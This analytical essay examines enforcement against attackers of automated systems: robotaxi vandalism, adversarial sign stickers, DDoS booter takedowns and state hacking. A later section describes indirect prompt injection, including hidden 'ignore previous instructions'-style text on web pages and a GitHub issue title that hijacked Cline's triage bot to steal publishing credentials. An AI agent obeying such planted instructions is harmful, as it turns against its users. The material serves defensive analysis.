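### Cones, knives and fire

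Most attackers use everyday objects. In July 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel encouraged people to stop driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets (Fortune, 2024). In Denver in autumn 2026, a man blocked Waymos with his car and traffic cones, then threw eggs at them. Tangermann (2026) explains in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that the cones work because the cars treat them as marking places they must not enter.

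Some attackers damage the cars or threaten the people in them. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Self-Driving Vans Were Attacked at Least 21 Times in 2018* (2019) describes a man in Arizona who waved a handgun at a Waymo van and the employee operating it. Fortune (2025) reports that a man with a hatchet chased several taxis in San Francisco run by Cruise, then a rival of Waymo. The Independent reports that Waymo sued a Tesla owner for allegedly ramming one of its cars on purpose. The Autopian reports that a man pounded on a Waymo's windows and threatened to murder its three passengers for "giving money to a robot".

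People also attack the sensors by hand. In July 2025 a man allegedly dived onto the bonnet of a Waymo in San Francisco and put a cone over the sensor dome on its roof. A year later a man in East Hollywood climbed onto another Waymo and pulled devices off its roof. Both methods cut off sensor data without feeding the car false data.

When someone puts a cone in the road to stop a robotaxi, the model recognises the cone correctly and the car stops as its designers intended, so the cone isn't an adversarial example. A more robust model wouldn't help, and recognising cones more reliably would, if anything, make the car easier to trap. Gilmer and colleagues predicted in 2018 that attackers would prefer crude methods to subtle ones, and so far attackers of robotaxis have done so.

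### No confirmed case of an adversarial sign

As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed case of anyone maliciously using an adversarial sticker, sign or projected image against a vehicle on a public road. The known examples come from researchers.

*Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) describes black and white stickers that make a model misread street signs. The researchers placed them on Street View images because altering real signs "may be illegal or dangerous". The law seems to have some deterrent effect on people who know how to carry out the attack, though these researchers were unlikely to want to cause a crash anyway.

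A successful attack might also leave no record. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes patches that look to people like a company logo or graffiti but that a model classifies as a particular traffic sign. An attacker could wear one on a T-shirt or stick it to the back of a vehicle, and the paper counts the lack of suspicion as an advantage. If a car brakes for one of these patches, the car's owner will probably assume it was an ordinary error.

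What the absence of cases proves depends on how many attacks somebody would recognise. Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver and add about 4 million a week, according to Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. With no confirmed case in that distance, the 95% upper limit on the rate of attacks is roughly

3 / (miles driven × share of attacks recognised)

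The upper limit on the attack rate is one attack per 90 million miles if investigators would recognise every attack. If they would recognise only one in a hundred, the limit rises to one per 900,000 miles, and Waymo's cars could be attacked four times a week without anyone knowing.

Attacks using stickers on signs seem unlikely to happen four times a week. A sticker stays in place and affects one Waymo after another, so the company's engineers should notice repeated errors at the same junction. They would find it much harder to connect a few errors caused by a man walking around in a T-shirt with an adversarial pattern.

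### How far each case got

Crude attacks leave more evidence, and some have led to arrests. The table covers eight cases in which someone attacked a Waymo or used one in a crime.

| Case | Suspect | Furthest stage reported |
|---|---|---|
| Arson, San Francisco, February 2024 | Identified | Charges |
| Attempted theft, Los Angeles, March 2024 | Caught at the scene | Arrest |
| Tyre slashing, San Francisco, June 2024 | Caught after attacks on other vehicles | Charges, held without bail |
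| Four attacks, San Francisco, July and August 2025 | Identified | Charges, in custody |
| Burglar's getaway, San Francisco, January 2026 | Unidentified | Search warrant |
| Smashed windscreen, San Francisco, May 2026 | None named | Police report |
| Damage to the roof, East Hollywood, July 2026 | Caught at the scene | Arrest |
| About 30 eggings, Denver, from September 2026 | Car identified, driver not | Prosecutors doubt there was a crime |

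The announcements and news reports on these cases include no convictions. Some defendants may have been convicted since without it being reported, because local news outlets cover an arrest more readily than a plea a year later.

The tyre-slashing case is the best evidence that a car's cameras help. The San Francisco District Attorney (2024) charged a 36-year-old with 17 counts of vandalism over three days, and cameras in the Waymos recorded every incident. But the footage alone did not lead to the arrest. According to the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Makes Arrest in Serial Vandalism Case Involving Autonomous Vehicles 24-072* (2024), officers were answering a call about slashed tyres on 26 June when people flagged them down about more slashings nearby. They arrested the suspect over seven vehicles damaged that day and three Waymos damaged earlier.

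A court released the suspect after two days without bail. Police arrested the suspect again on 3 July after linking them to 17 more Waymos, and this time a judge ordered detention, KQED reported. Angry people on the street had helped police find the suspect, and the investigation then raised the number of alleged offences from ten to 27. That investigation matters for incapacitation as well as punishment, because the number of incidents helped prosecutors argue that the suspect was a risk to the public.

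Police in East Hollywood needed even less from the car. One Saturday afternoon in July 2026, somebody called them about a shirtless man on top of a vehicle, damaging its windscreen. Officers arrested him at the scene on suspicion of vandalism, and a bystander filmed him, according to MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026). The first two steps from attack to punishment, noticing the attack and identifying the attacker, took only minutes. Two days later, he faced possible charges.

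Unlike an ordinary parked car, a robotaxi can also have a company employee as a witness. When a man climbed into the driver's seat of a Waymo in Los Angeles and tried to drive off, an employee told him over the car's speakers to get out. He ignored the warning, so the employee called the police, who arrested him, according to the LAPD's *Suspect Arrested in Attempt Vehicle Theft of Fully Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service Vehicle* (2024). The employee acted much like one of Nagin's sentinels but didn't deter the man.

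An earlier arrest also did not deter the man accused of the four attacks in 2025. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) lists incidents on three dates, all in daylight, including two near the same junction less than half an hour apart. At the time he was on release in other felony cases, one of which also involved damage to a Waymo. In the last incident, prosecutors say, he yelled incoherently and stamped on the windscreen until it caved in, while a passenger was inside. If that is accurate, he probably wasn't weighing the gain against the expected punishment, and more cameras would have helped to convict him but not to deter him.

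### Footage without a name

The East Hollywood suspect was still on the roof, so nobody needed to identify him from video. When offenders have left the scene, the 29 cameras have been less useful than one would expect.

In January 2026 a burglar stole athletic clothes from a San Francisco yoga studio and rode away in a Waymo that was waiting outside. He hadn't attacked the car, but a passenger should be the easiest person for a robotaxi company to identify, since every ride is tied to an account and there are cameras inside. In April police filed a warrant for the account details and the video. The account didn't lead them to him, and TechSpot points out that people can open one with stolen payment details or a disposable phone. Waymo no longer had the interior video, and the faces in its exterior footage were blurred for privacy. As of June, police had not publicly identified a suspect.

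Like the woman at her keyboard, the burglar had in effect used an identity he could throw away. It was the only one the company held, even though he was physically present, on camera and in a car that had a record of his destination. The police might have obtained footage of his face if they had asked within days, so the delay mattered more than the number of cameras.

In May 2026, two people in San Francisco's Marina District spent about ten minutes smashing the windscreen of a stationary Waymo while its passenger sat in the front seat, unable to get the company to move the car. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that Waymo refused to give the passenger the video because his request lacked a proper legal basis. Police recorded the incident as "malicious mischief", and Barmann writes that they couldn't seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo, as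 owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges.

Because Waymo holds the evidence, it can decide whether a case against an attacker goes any further. It may have good reasons not to pursue someone for breaking a windscreen, including the publicity that a trial would bring. A passenger who thought he was about to die in the attack would weigh the decision differently, and so would later passengers.

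### A known car but perhaps no crime

The Denver case stalled over whether egging the cars was an offence. Waymo counts at least 30 eggings since its service opened there in September 2026, and one of its investigators reported seven to the police, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). Police have photographs and video of a bearded man with a ponytail, and they know his silver Toyota Corolla belongs to a company that leases cars to Lyft drivers.

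Investigators don't have the man's name, although a leasing company should know who had its car. They may have little legal basis for demanding the company's records if they can't point to a crime. A spokesman for the Denver District Attorney said, "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed." But Tangermann reports that the office is collecting evidence of possible damage and working with the City Attorney on a legal way to stop the man.

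Waymo says it suffered a loss because it had to take the cars out of service and clean them. Stumpf puts the cost of cleaning at up to $2,000, while Tangermann gives about $2,000 for all the incidents together, which would be about $67 for each of 30 eggings. If Tangermann's figure is right, the man may be costing Waymo more in lost fares and investigators' time than in cleaning.

Prosecutors have called the egging a civil matter. Waymo has sued an attacker before. After the 2024 tyre slashings, it sought about $22,000 in compensation and $66,000 in punitive damages from the suspect, according to The Independent. A lawsuit requires less proof than a prosecution, but the company still has to identify the attacker, and a defendant without money can't pay damages, which is Shavell's "judgment proof" problem. Other people who dislike robotaxis could also learn from the publicity that egging one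 may not be a crime.

### The fires of 2024 and 2025

On the night of 10 February 2024, a group in San Francisco's Chinatown vandalised an empty Waymo and somebody set it alight. Investigators identified a 14-year-old boy and searched his home on 27 March, more than six weeks later. According to the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Autonomous Vehicle Arson Update 24-034* (2024), the District Attorney filed charges. Both that update and KTVU's *Waymo vandalism in San Francisco Chinatown pinned on teen, charges forthcoming* mention one suspect from the group. Police did not say whether the car's footage led them to him. The public may never learn the outcome because he was a minor.

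The Los Angeles protests of June 2025 allow a comparison, close to an experiment, between attacks on robotaxis and other crimes committed during the same unrest. People protesting against immigration raids vandalised and burned Waymos downtown. The cars cost an estimated $150,000 to $200,000 each, but the city's police told Fortune at the time that they didn't know whether anyone had filed a report. By 17 June, nine days after the worst evening, prosecutors had charged 30 people over the protests. The cases described in the Los Angeles County District Attorney's *District Attorney Hochman Announces Additional Charges Filed in Connection to Immigration Protests* (2025) include a burned police car, a looted Apple Store and a laser aimed at a police helicopter. None involves a Waymo, though the list is only a selection.

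That same evening, also downtown, people threw rocks and burning debris at highway patrol officers trapped under a road bridge, and a patrol car caught fire. Six people pleaded guilty to federal charges (Justice Department, 2026). One received 37 months in prison and was ordered to pay $253,415 (Justice Department sentencing announcement, 2026).

The people who attacked the patrol car and those who attacked the Waymos were probably much alike, and both groups acted in front of cameras, so the difference in outcome more likely came from the victims. Police officers were in danger and could testify, and prosecutors had strong reasons to pursue the case. An empty robotaxi is insured, and its owner may not file a report. Someone who burned a Waymo that evening might reasonably have expected to get away with it, even within range of its cameras.

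### Counting attacks

None of this is enough to estimate an attacker's chance of being caught. That would require a count of all attacks and of the arrests and convictions that followed, which no company, police force or regulator appears to publish. The closest available figure is the one in Jalopnik's headline, at least 21 attacks in the Phoenix area in 2018, which The New York Times took from police reports.

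Police reports miss many attacks. In Denver they covered 7 of 30 (23%). If police heard about the same share in 2018, the 21 attacks they recorded would imply a total of about 90, though companies may well be more likely to report a slashed tyre than a thrown egg.

The Denver case also gives a rough lower limit on how often people attack Waymos. At 4 million miles a week, the whole fleet would have driven about 48 million miles in the twelve weeks from early September, so the Denver man's 30 attacks alone come to one per 1.6 million miles. No adversarial sign has been confirmed in 270 million miles. Even allowing for stickers that nobody recognises, a robotaxi is far more likely to be attacked by an angry person than to encounter a mathematically optimised sticker.

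News reports can't fill the gap, because they cover some kinds of incident much more than others. Police usually issue a statement when they arrest somebody, but rarely when they close a case without an arrest. Fires and trapped passengers make the news more often than blocked junctions do. The eight cases in the table therefore overstate both the share of attackers who get caught and the violence of the average attack.

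Databases built from the news have the same problem. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harm involving AI systems, includes the May attack in the Marina District based on one newspaper article. The passenger told a reporter about the attack in July. If he hadn't, the database might not include it.

### What the law covers

Prosecutors in these cases relied on general offences, mainly vandalism. In California the seriousness of vandalism depends largely on the repair cost, with a threshold at $400, though earlier convictions can make the offence more serious even when the cost is lower. This approach works for damaged tyres and windscreens but works poorly for attacks that cause harm by changing how the car behaves, because a sticker that peels off a sign in one piece causes hardly any damage to the sign.

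Traffic law fills much of this gap. California's Vehicle Code forbids attaching anything to an official traffic sign without authority, even if the sign is not damaged, and raises the penalty if someone is hurt. The man at the junction would therefore commit an offence by putting his sticker on the sign. In England and Wales, the Road Traffic Act 1988 allows up to seven years in prison for deliberately interfering with a vehicle or traffic equipment where the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. In 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommended a separate offence for wrongful interference with automated vehicles that kills or seriously injures someone.

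The logo patches are a harder case. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* argues that such patches don't break traffic regulations, since they resemble ordinary adverts. California also bans unofficial signs that imitate official ones, but a court would have to decide whether a logo imitates a stop sign when only a computer detects the likeness. Under the English test, a reasonable person looking at a T-shirt would see no danger. If the wearer meant to cause a crash and somebody died, prosecutors could use homicide law, but they would have to prove what he knew about the pattern.

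A Florida case shows how severe the penalty can be and how much depends on attribution. In 1996, three teenagers died when they drove through a junction near Tampa where the stop sign was missing. A jury convicted three young people of manslaughter the next year, and each received 15 years in prison. They admitted stealing other signs but denied taking that one, and an appeal court overturned the convictions in 2001. If an attacker put an adversarial sticker on a stop sign, prosecutors would have to prove who put it there and that it fooled the car. The car's logs could settle the second point if the manufacturer kept them.

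An attacker who confesses to a clear offence may still face little penalty. A 33-year-old man in Minneapolis admitted doing more than $20,000 of damage to six Teslas, some of it caught on video. Prosecutors proposed a programme for first-time offenders instead of charging him, partly so that he could keep his job and repay the owners, according to the Star Tribune's *Authorities won't charge man caught on video vandalizing Teslas in Minneapolis*. Because he had a job, being named in the newspaper may have been a larger punishment than the programme.

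### The objection to cameras on every street

The cameras that help police catch vandals also film everyone the cars pass. Safe Street Rebel, the group behind the traffic cones, called the cars a "surveillance nightmare" in 2023. Passengers have reasons to worry too, since Waymo reported its own riders to police in San Mateo, California, in July 2026. One commenter on the police department's Facebook page accused the company of "snitching", Police1 reported. According to The Next Web (2026), riders lose the adult in the front seat and get cameras that are always on and a company that will call the police.

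Waymo says it checks whether each police request is legally valid and may refuse or narrow it. It also says that it doesn't use facial recognition, and that its staff may watch live video during a trip in more urgent circumstances. The San Francisco detective who received footage with blurred faces ran into such limits. The fleet therefore deters less than its cameras suggest, at least among people who know about the limits.

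An operator could reduce the conflict between keeping evidence and protecting privacy by deleting most video quickly and saving only the minutes around a blow to the car, a blockage or an unexplained stop. This would preserve the evidence in nearly all the attacks described here without keeping footage of most passers-by for long. It would work less well when a car obeyed a fake road sign without any apparent trouble, because the video could be deleted before anyone asked for it.

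More cameras may also provoke some of the attacks they record. In an early case, prosecutors said a man admitted burning a Google self-driving car because he believed that "Google was watching him". Williams reports in *Fearing surveillance, man allegedly shot at Google and set self-driving car ablaze* that the arson charge carried up to 20 years in prison. Investigators linked the fire to two earlier attacks partly because the attacker had used a similar car and parked in the same spot.

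## Enforcement against cybercriminals and other remote attackers

A remote attacker leaves no physical evidence at the scene, such as a parked car, that could link her attacks, and she may live in a country whose police have no interest in finding her.

### How distance weakens enforcement

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods the victim with traffic from many machines at once, and the victim may learn almost nothing about who ordered it. Anyone can buy such attacks from a "booter", a website that sells them by subscription from a few dollars a month. Many booters send small requests to badly configured machines around the world and forge the victim's address as the sender's, so the machines send their much larger replies to the victim. Researchers' decoy machines can record the victims of these attacks, but not where the attacks came from (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025,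 *Assessing the Aftermath*).

A flood of traffic is obvious, but a victim may not notice a stolen password or false data planted in a training set for months. By then, the companies whose machines the attacker used may have deleted their logs. Suspects also destroy evidence. After police seized a group of booters in December 2022, many operators erased their logs before reopening.

Police face legal obstacles when an investigation leads abroad. The conduct may need to be a crime in both countries, and police need access to data stored in the other country and a way to extradite the suspect. BRINK News' *Are the Trade-Offs for Reducing Cross-Border Cybercrime Manageable?* describes an investigation that was much less effective because some of the countries involved had not ratified common rules on these issues.

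Distance also lets an attacker use the same attack on many victims, Third Way's *Reader's Guide to Understanding the US Cyber Enforcement Architecture and Budget* points out, in many countries at once. If she prepares an attack once and tries it on n victims, it pays when

n × sB > k + dF

Suppose the attack works on 1% of the people she targets, earns $20 each time and costs $200 to prepare, and her expected punishment is $6. She loses about $206 if she targets one person but makes about $1,800 if she targets 10,000, and each victim who pays loses too little for the police to investigate. More victims mean more complaints and evidence, so d should rise somewhat with n, but the man at the junction has to risk arrest again for every new sign.

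### How many cybercrimes lead to an arrest

The best-known estimate, from the American think tank Third Way's 2018 paper *To Catch a Hacker*, is that US authorities make an arrest in fewer than 1% of the malicious cyber incidents reported to the federal government each year. A later Third Way guide puts the rate at 3 in 1,000. According to Lawfare, the researchers took the number of computer-crime arrests that the Justice Department, the FBI and the Secret Service reported and divided it by the number of incidents. They used arrests because agencies don't consistently report indictments and prosecutions. The conviction rate is probably lower still.

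The figure is old, and newer data are too incomplete to produce a better one. The FBI received more than a million cybercrime complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.87 billion, according to TechTarget's *The prosecution gap*. But GAO, the US government's auditor, finds that the country lacks comprehensive data on cybercrime. The National Academies partly blame underreporting, and note that two laws from 2022 require the FBI to add cybercrime to the national crime statistics.

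An arrest rate of 0.3% per incident can understate an attacker's chance of being caught, because one attacker may commit many offences. If police arrest all three members of a gang that defrauded 1,000 people, the rate is still 0.3%. Someone who commits 100 reported offences, each with an independent 0.3% risk of arrest, has a 26% chance of being arrested. But the rate also excludes unreported incidents, so it overstates the chance of arrest per attack. If victims notice and report 30% of attacks, that chance is 0.09%, close to the invented 0.06% for the woman at her keyboard.

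### The Budapest Convention

The Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Budapest in 2001, requires its members to outlaw the same kinds of computer crime and to help with each other's investigations. *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) estimates how DDoS attacks on a country changed once it enforced the convention, using a sample of attacks with forged addresses recorded in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008.

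Enforcing the convention was associated with a fall of nearly 12% in attacks. Countries that enforced it but opted out of parts of its international cooperation saw no such fall. This suggests that attackers respond to the chance that foreign police will pursue them, but not much to the wording of a statute.

According to HKUST (2017), the university where Hui works, the study also found that the convention pushes crime towards countries that haven't signed it. The 12% figure therefore overstates how many attacks the convention prevented worldwide. For example, if attacks on members fell from 10,000 to 8,800, but 700 of those 1,200 attacks hit other countries instead, the convention prevented only 500.

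Governments also choose when to join a cybercrime treaty, and one that ratifies may be spending more on network security at the same time. That spending would reduce attacks even if the treaty deterred no one. The lack of an effect in countries that opted out is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because those governments may also have cared less about security.

### Police action against DDoS-for-hire services

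Researchers can study the effects of enforcement on booters almost week by week. In December 2018, the FBI took down 15 booter websites. For *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) examined five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and bought attacks on their own equipment to learn how to recognize booter traffic. They found only a temporary reduction in attack traffic, and one booter soon reopened at a new address. A separate study by Cambridge researchers also found that attacks fell for only a few weeks, after which a large surviving booter took over much of the market.

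Police tried again on a larger scale on 14 December 2022. They seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating, and arrested seven people in the United States and Britain. In May 2023, they seized 13 more addresses. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered.

Vu and colleagues, some of whom helped the police select targets, followed four sets of attack counts over two years. Their model estimates how far the number of attacks departed from the level expected from past trends and the time of year. The last three columns convert the model's coefficients into percentages.

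| Source of the counts | Weekly attacks before and after December 2022 | Effect of December 2022 seizures | Effect of May 2023 seizures | Christmas 2021, with no seizures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy machines (Hopscotch) | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | +27% | −37% |
| Decoy machines (AmpPot) | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | −33% | +24% |
| Networks monitored by the company Netscout | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | +3% | −18% |
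| Booters' own figures | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | 0% | −9% |

The Netscout row covers only attacks that use UDP, the internet protocol that booters commonly exploit. All four estimates for December 2022 are statistically significant, but none of those for May 2023 are. The AmpPot estimate for May 2023 is compatible with anything from a 58% fall to a 9% rise, so the May seizures may have had an effect that the data were too noisy to show.

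Some of the drop in attacks after the December seizures may be seasonal. The last column shows a significant drop of about the same size in two of the four sources a year earlier, when police had seized nothing. Attacks often decline around Christmas, and Vu and colleagues accept that the true effect of the takedown may be smaller than their estimates.

Attacks also returned to their earlier level within about six weeks. The researchers summarize the fall as 20% to 40%. A fall of that size lasting six weeks means 2% to 5% fewer attacks over a year.

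The seizures did more lasting damage to the businesses. Of the 48 booters, 23 never came back, and the owners of two of those offered their websites or code for sale. The other 25 typically reopened within a day, but their new sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. Attacks recovered anyway, so customers must have found other services or methods.

Advertising may have temporarily reduced demand for booters. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA bought Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. The effect vanished soon after the adverts stopped, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. The adverts reached people before they committed the crime,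 as an officer on the street does, and Nagin found the best evidence for this kind of policing.

Booter customers are also easier to deter than most online attackers. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy or similar service that hides the visitor's address, and none came through Tor, the best-known anonymity network. Police could have traced many of these visitors but believe most are minors and prefer to warn them. On the main hacking forum, Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest than five years earlier, when users mostly mocked the British police for lacking skill. In December 2024, police seized 27 more booters and identified 300 users for further action. The researchers' attack counts end in June 2023, so they can't show whether pursuing customers worked better than closing booters.

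### Naming and indicting state hackers

Police can't arrest a hacker whose own government employs him, so other governments name that government in public, indict its officers and impose sanctions.

China is the usual example of success. In May 2014, the United States indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking American companies. In September 2015, after the United States had threatened sanctions, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that Chinese groups had broken into far fewer networks since mid-2014. It attributed the decline partly to American pressure and public exposure, and partly to Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese army. The decline began more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement can't have caused all of it. By late 2018, American officials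 were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

Other cases support the view that naming the states behind attacks deters them little. The United States indicted twelve Russian military intelligence officers in 2018 for hacking the Democratic Party. Four years later, in 2022, Western governments blamed Russia for disabling a satellite network used in Ukraine just as Russia's invasion began. American prosecutors also charged a North Korean programmer in 2018 over WannaCry, which had locked computers around the world. In February 2025, the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. A government already under heavy sanctions or at war has little to fear from another accusation.

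These cases don't show what the same governments would have done if nobody had named them. Indictments also affect the people named in them. In July 2025, Italian police arrested a Chinese man at Milan's airport because American prosecutors had accused him of hacking for China's security service. Hackers who hear of this may avoid foreign holidays, and some may choose a different career, although the agency can replace them. Public accusations can also have benefits besides deterrence, such as helping likely victims learn which methods to look for. These benefits depend on naming the right country, and wrong accusations weaken deterrence.

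### Hidden instructions for AI agents

Remote attackers have begun to target AI agents through indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The technique works because an agent receives its user's request and the outside content as one stretch of text and cannot reliably tell which parts to treat as instructions.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) report one of the first large searches for such instructions, which covered 1.2 billion web addresses, mostly in an archive from October 2025. They looked for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as commands to ignore previous instructions, and checked the matches to remove tutorials and news stories. With two further sources, they confirmed 15,387 injections, some of which had more than one aim.

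| Aim of the hidden instruction | Number |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Make an AI visitor reveal itself | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Most people who place these injections aren't criminals. Site operators placed about 81% of the injections in the web archive, often to keep AI crawlers away from their content. Deterring them would be pointless even where possible, since many are defending their own property.

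The injections also rarely worked. In 5,200 trials, 13 models summarised pages that contained them. Smaller models given a page as plain text obeyed most often, in up to 8% of trials. When the page kept its structure, models obeyed in about 1% of trials or fewer.

The archive gives a rare measurement of the attack rate, p. About one page in 124,000 contained an injection, so an agent that read a million random pages would encounter about eight injections and, at the 8% rate, follow fewer than one. This estimate is too optimistic because a search for known phrases misses attacks worded in new ways, and because real attackers put instructions where a valuable agent will read them rather than on random pages.

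In April 2026, Google reported similar results from its own search of the public web. Most cases were pranks, attempts to influence search results or experiments by individual site owners, and few used the advanced techniques that researchers had published. But the number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's explanation, like Becker's, is that attackers weigh costs against benefits. It says agents are becoming more valuable to hijack while AI makes the attacks cheaper.

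Later reports suggest that attackers seeking money have begun using prompt injection. In March 2026, *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described injections on live websites. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. By August, criminals were developing tools for injection attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

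The clearest case of harm involved Cline, a popular AI coding tool. Its developers used an AI bot to sort the problem reports that anyone could file on the code-sharing site GitHub. On 9 February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan published a way to hijack the bot, and somebody used it eight days later, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), from the grith.ai blog, reports that the attacker hid an instruction in the title of a problem report. The bot followed it, which helped the attacker get the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. For eight hours, everyone who installed or updated Cline also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to their machine. The compromised version was downloaded about 4,000 times.

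OpenClaw itself wasn't malicious, and Cline found no evidence that anyone had taken user data. The AI Incident Database lists the attacker as unknown.

In 2017, researchers published stickers that fool sign-recognition models, but no attack using one on a public road has been confirmed. The Cline attack took eight days. The attacker didn't have to travel or build anything physical, could use a published method, and could have filed another message if the first had failed. That first message reached thousands of machines.

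### What a ban can do

AI companies can punish some attackers without a court by closing their accounts. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described a group that had used its model Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The company spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and informed victims and the authorities. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024. These reports show that companies can tie accounts to an operation and sometimes to a country, but they seldom name a person, as a prosecutor would need to.

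Companies can only report the misuse they detect, so their counts don't show what share of malicious users they ban. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a beginner breached 14 companies with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, which did most of the work. The beginner also made careless mistakes. If AI makes people better at breaking in but not at hiding, it may for a time produce many attackers who are fairly easy to catch.

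A ban costs a determined attacker little more than the price of a new account, and sometimes the attacker is using a stolen account, so the ban falls on its owner. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report by the security company VulnCheck, describes attackers who broke into Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and stole credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude.

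Bans don't stop people who run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Someone who runs such a model on her own computer has no account to lose and leaves no record with the developer, and the developer can't recall the copies. She can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. But she needs powerful hardware, and if she rents it, the cloud company may be able to identify her. Bans therefore matter most when the best closed models are much more useful for attacks than the open ones.

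Bans are even less useful against indirect prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need an account with the AI company, because the victim's own agent carries out the instructions.

### Why attackers use few of the available flaws

Most known software flaws never lead to a known attack. VulnCheck keeps a list of flaws that attackers have used, and Garrity added 495 to it in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4% of the number of flaws newly recorded in the public catalogue over the same period (implying about 35,000). Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication, so the two groups only partly overlap, and the ratio is not the chance that a new flaw will ever be used.

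By the end of 2025, attackers had used 1% of the flaws catalogued that year, and a shortage of attack code doesn't explain the low share. VulnCheck (2026) counted more than 14,000 pieces of attack code for over 10,000 of the 2025 flaws, though much of the AI-written code was broken or fake. Attackers gain little from a flaw in an obscure program, and those who already have a method that works on thousands of machines have no reason to prepare another.

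The same probably applies to attacks on AI models. Researchers have published thousands, and most will never be used outside research. But a small share of flaws can do great harm. One third of the 495 flaws were in widely used systems for managing websites, where a single flaw can expose every site that runs the system.

AI has so far lowered the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit, because it helps people find flaws faster than attackers start using them. The share fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. In that half-year, recorded flaws rose by 45% from the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose by 10% to 495. If both growth rates continued for another six months, the share would fall to about 1.1%, but the number of newly exploited flaws would rise to about 545. A defender who watched only the share would wrongly think that the danger was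 receding.

Attackers use flaws found with AI no more often than other flaws. Garrity could identify 1,061 flaws found with AI, and attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. With so few cases, the true rate could be about 0.7% to 2.2%. Most of the 1,061 are flaws that defenders found and published. A flaw that a criminal or spy finds with AI and keeps secret won't enter the catalogue until somebody notices an attack that uses it.

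Some signs suggest that AI may yet push the number of exploited flaws up faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on VulnCheck's list fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers used in 2025, up from 71 the year before. But Garrity found no such jump in early attacks. Attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, much as in 2024 and 2025. Unlike VulnCheck, Rapid7 leaves out less serious flaws, so its count may have jumped because attackers are concentrating on the serious ones.

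Cheaper attack code would make more flaws worth using, but the share that attackers use is unlikely to rise very far because the value of what they can reach through those flaws wouldn't change. The greater change may be that more people can use the same few flaws, as the beginner who breached 14 companies suggests. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, now recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days, which protects a system whether or not anyone finds the attacker.

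## Methods for tracing an attack on a machine-learning model to its source

Investigators usually start with evidence the attack left behind, such as an altered image, a poisoned training file or a run of odd queries in a log. They can use this evidence to try to answer four questions, and each answer allows a different response.

| Question | Example of an answer | Response it allows |
|---|---|---|
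| Which method did the attacker use? | A known attack algorithm | Train the model against it |
| Which model copy or data source did the attack come from? | The copy sold to customer 7 | Withdraw the copy or delete the data |
| Which account sent it? | A login registered in March | Close the account |
| Which person is responsible? | A name, with evidence | Sue or prosecute |

Laboratory methods mostly identify a method, a copy, a data source or an account, but deterring the woman at her keyboard takes a name.

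### What an attack reveals about the attacker

*Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021) examines whether investigators can tell from an altered input which algorithm produced it, on which model and with which settings. The idea comes from ordinary cybersecurity, where investigators use a group's habitual tools and techniques to help link intrusions to that group. But anyone can download the popular attack algorithms, so identifying one of them narrows the suspects only to the people who have downloaded it.

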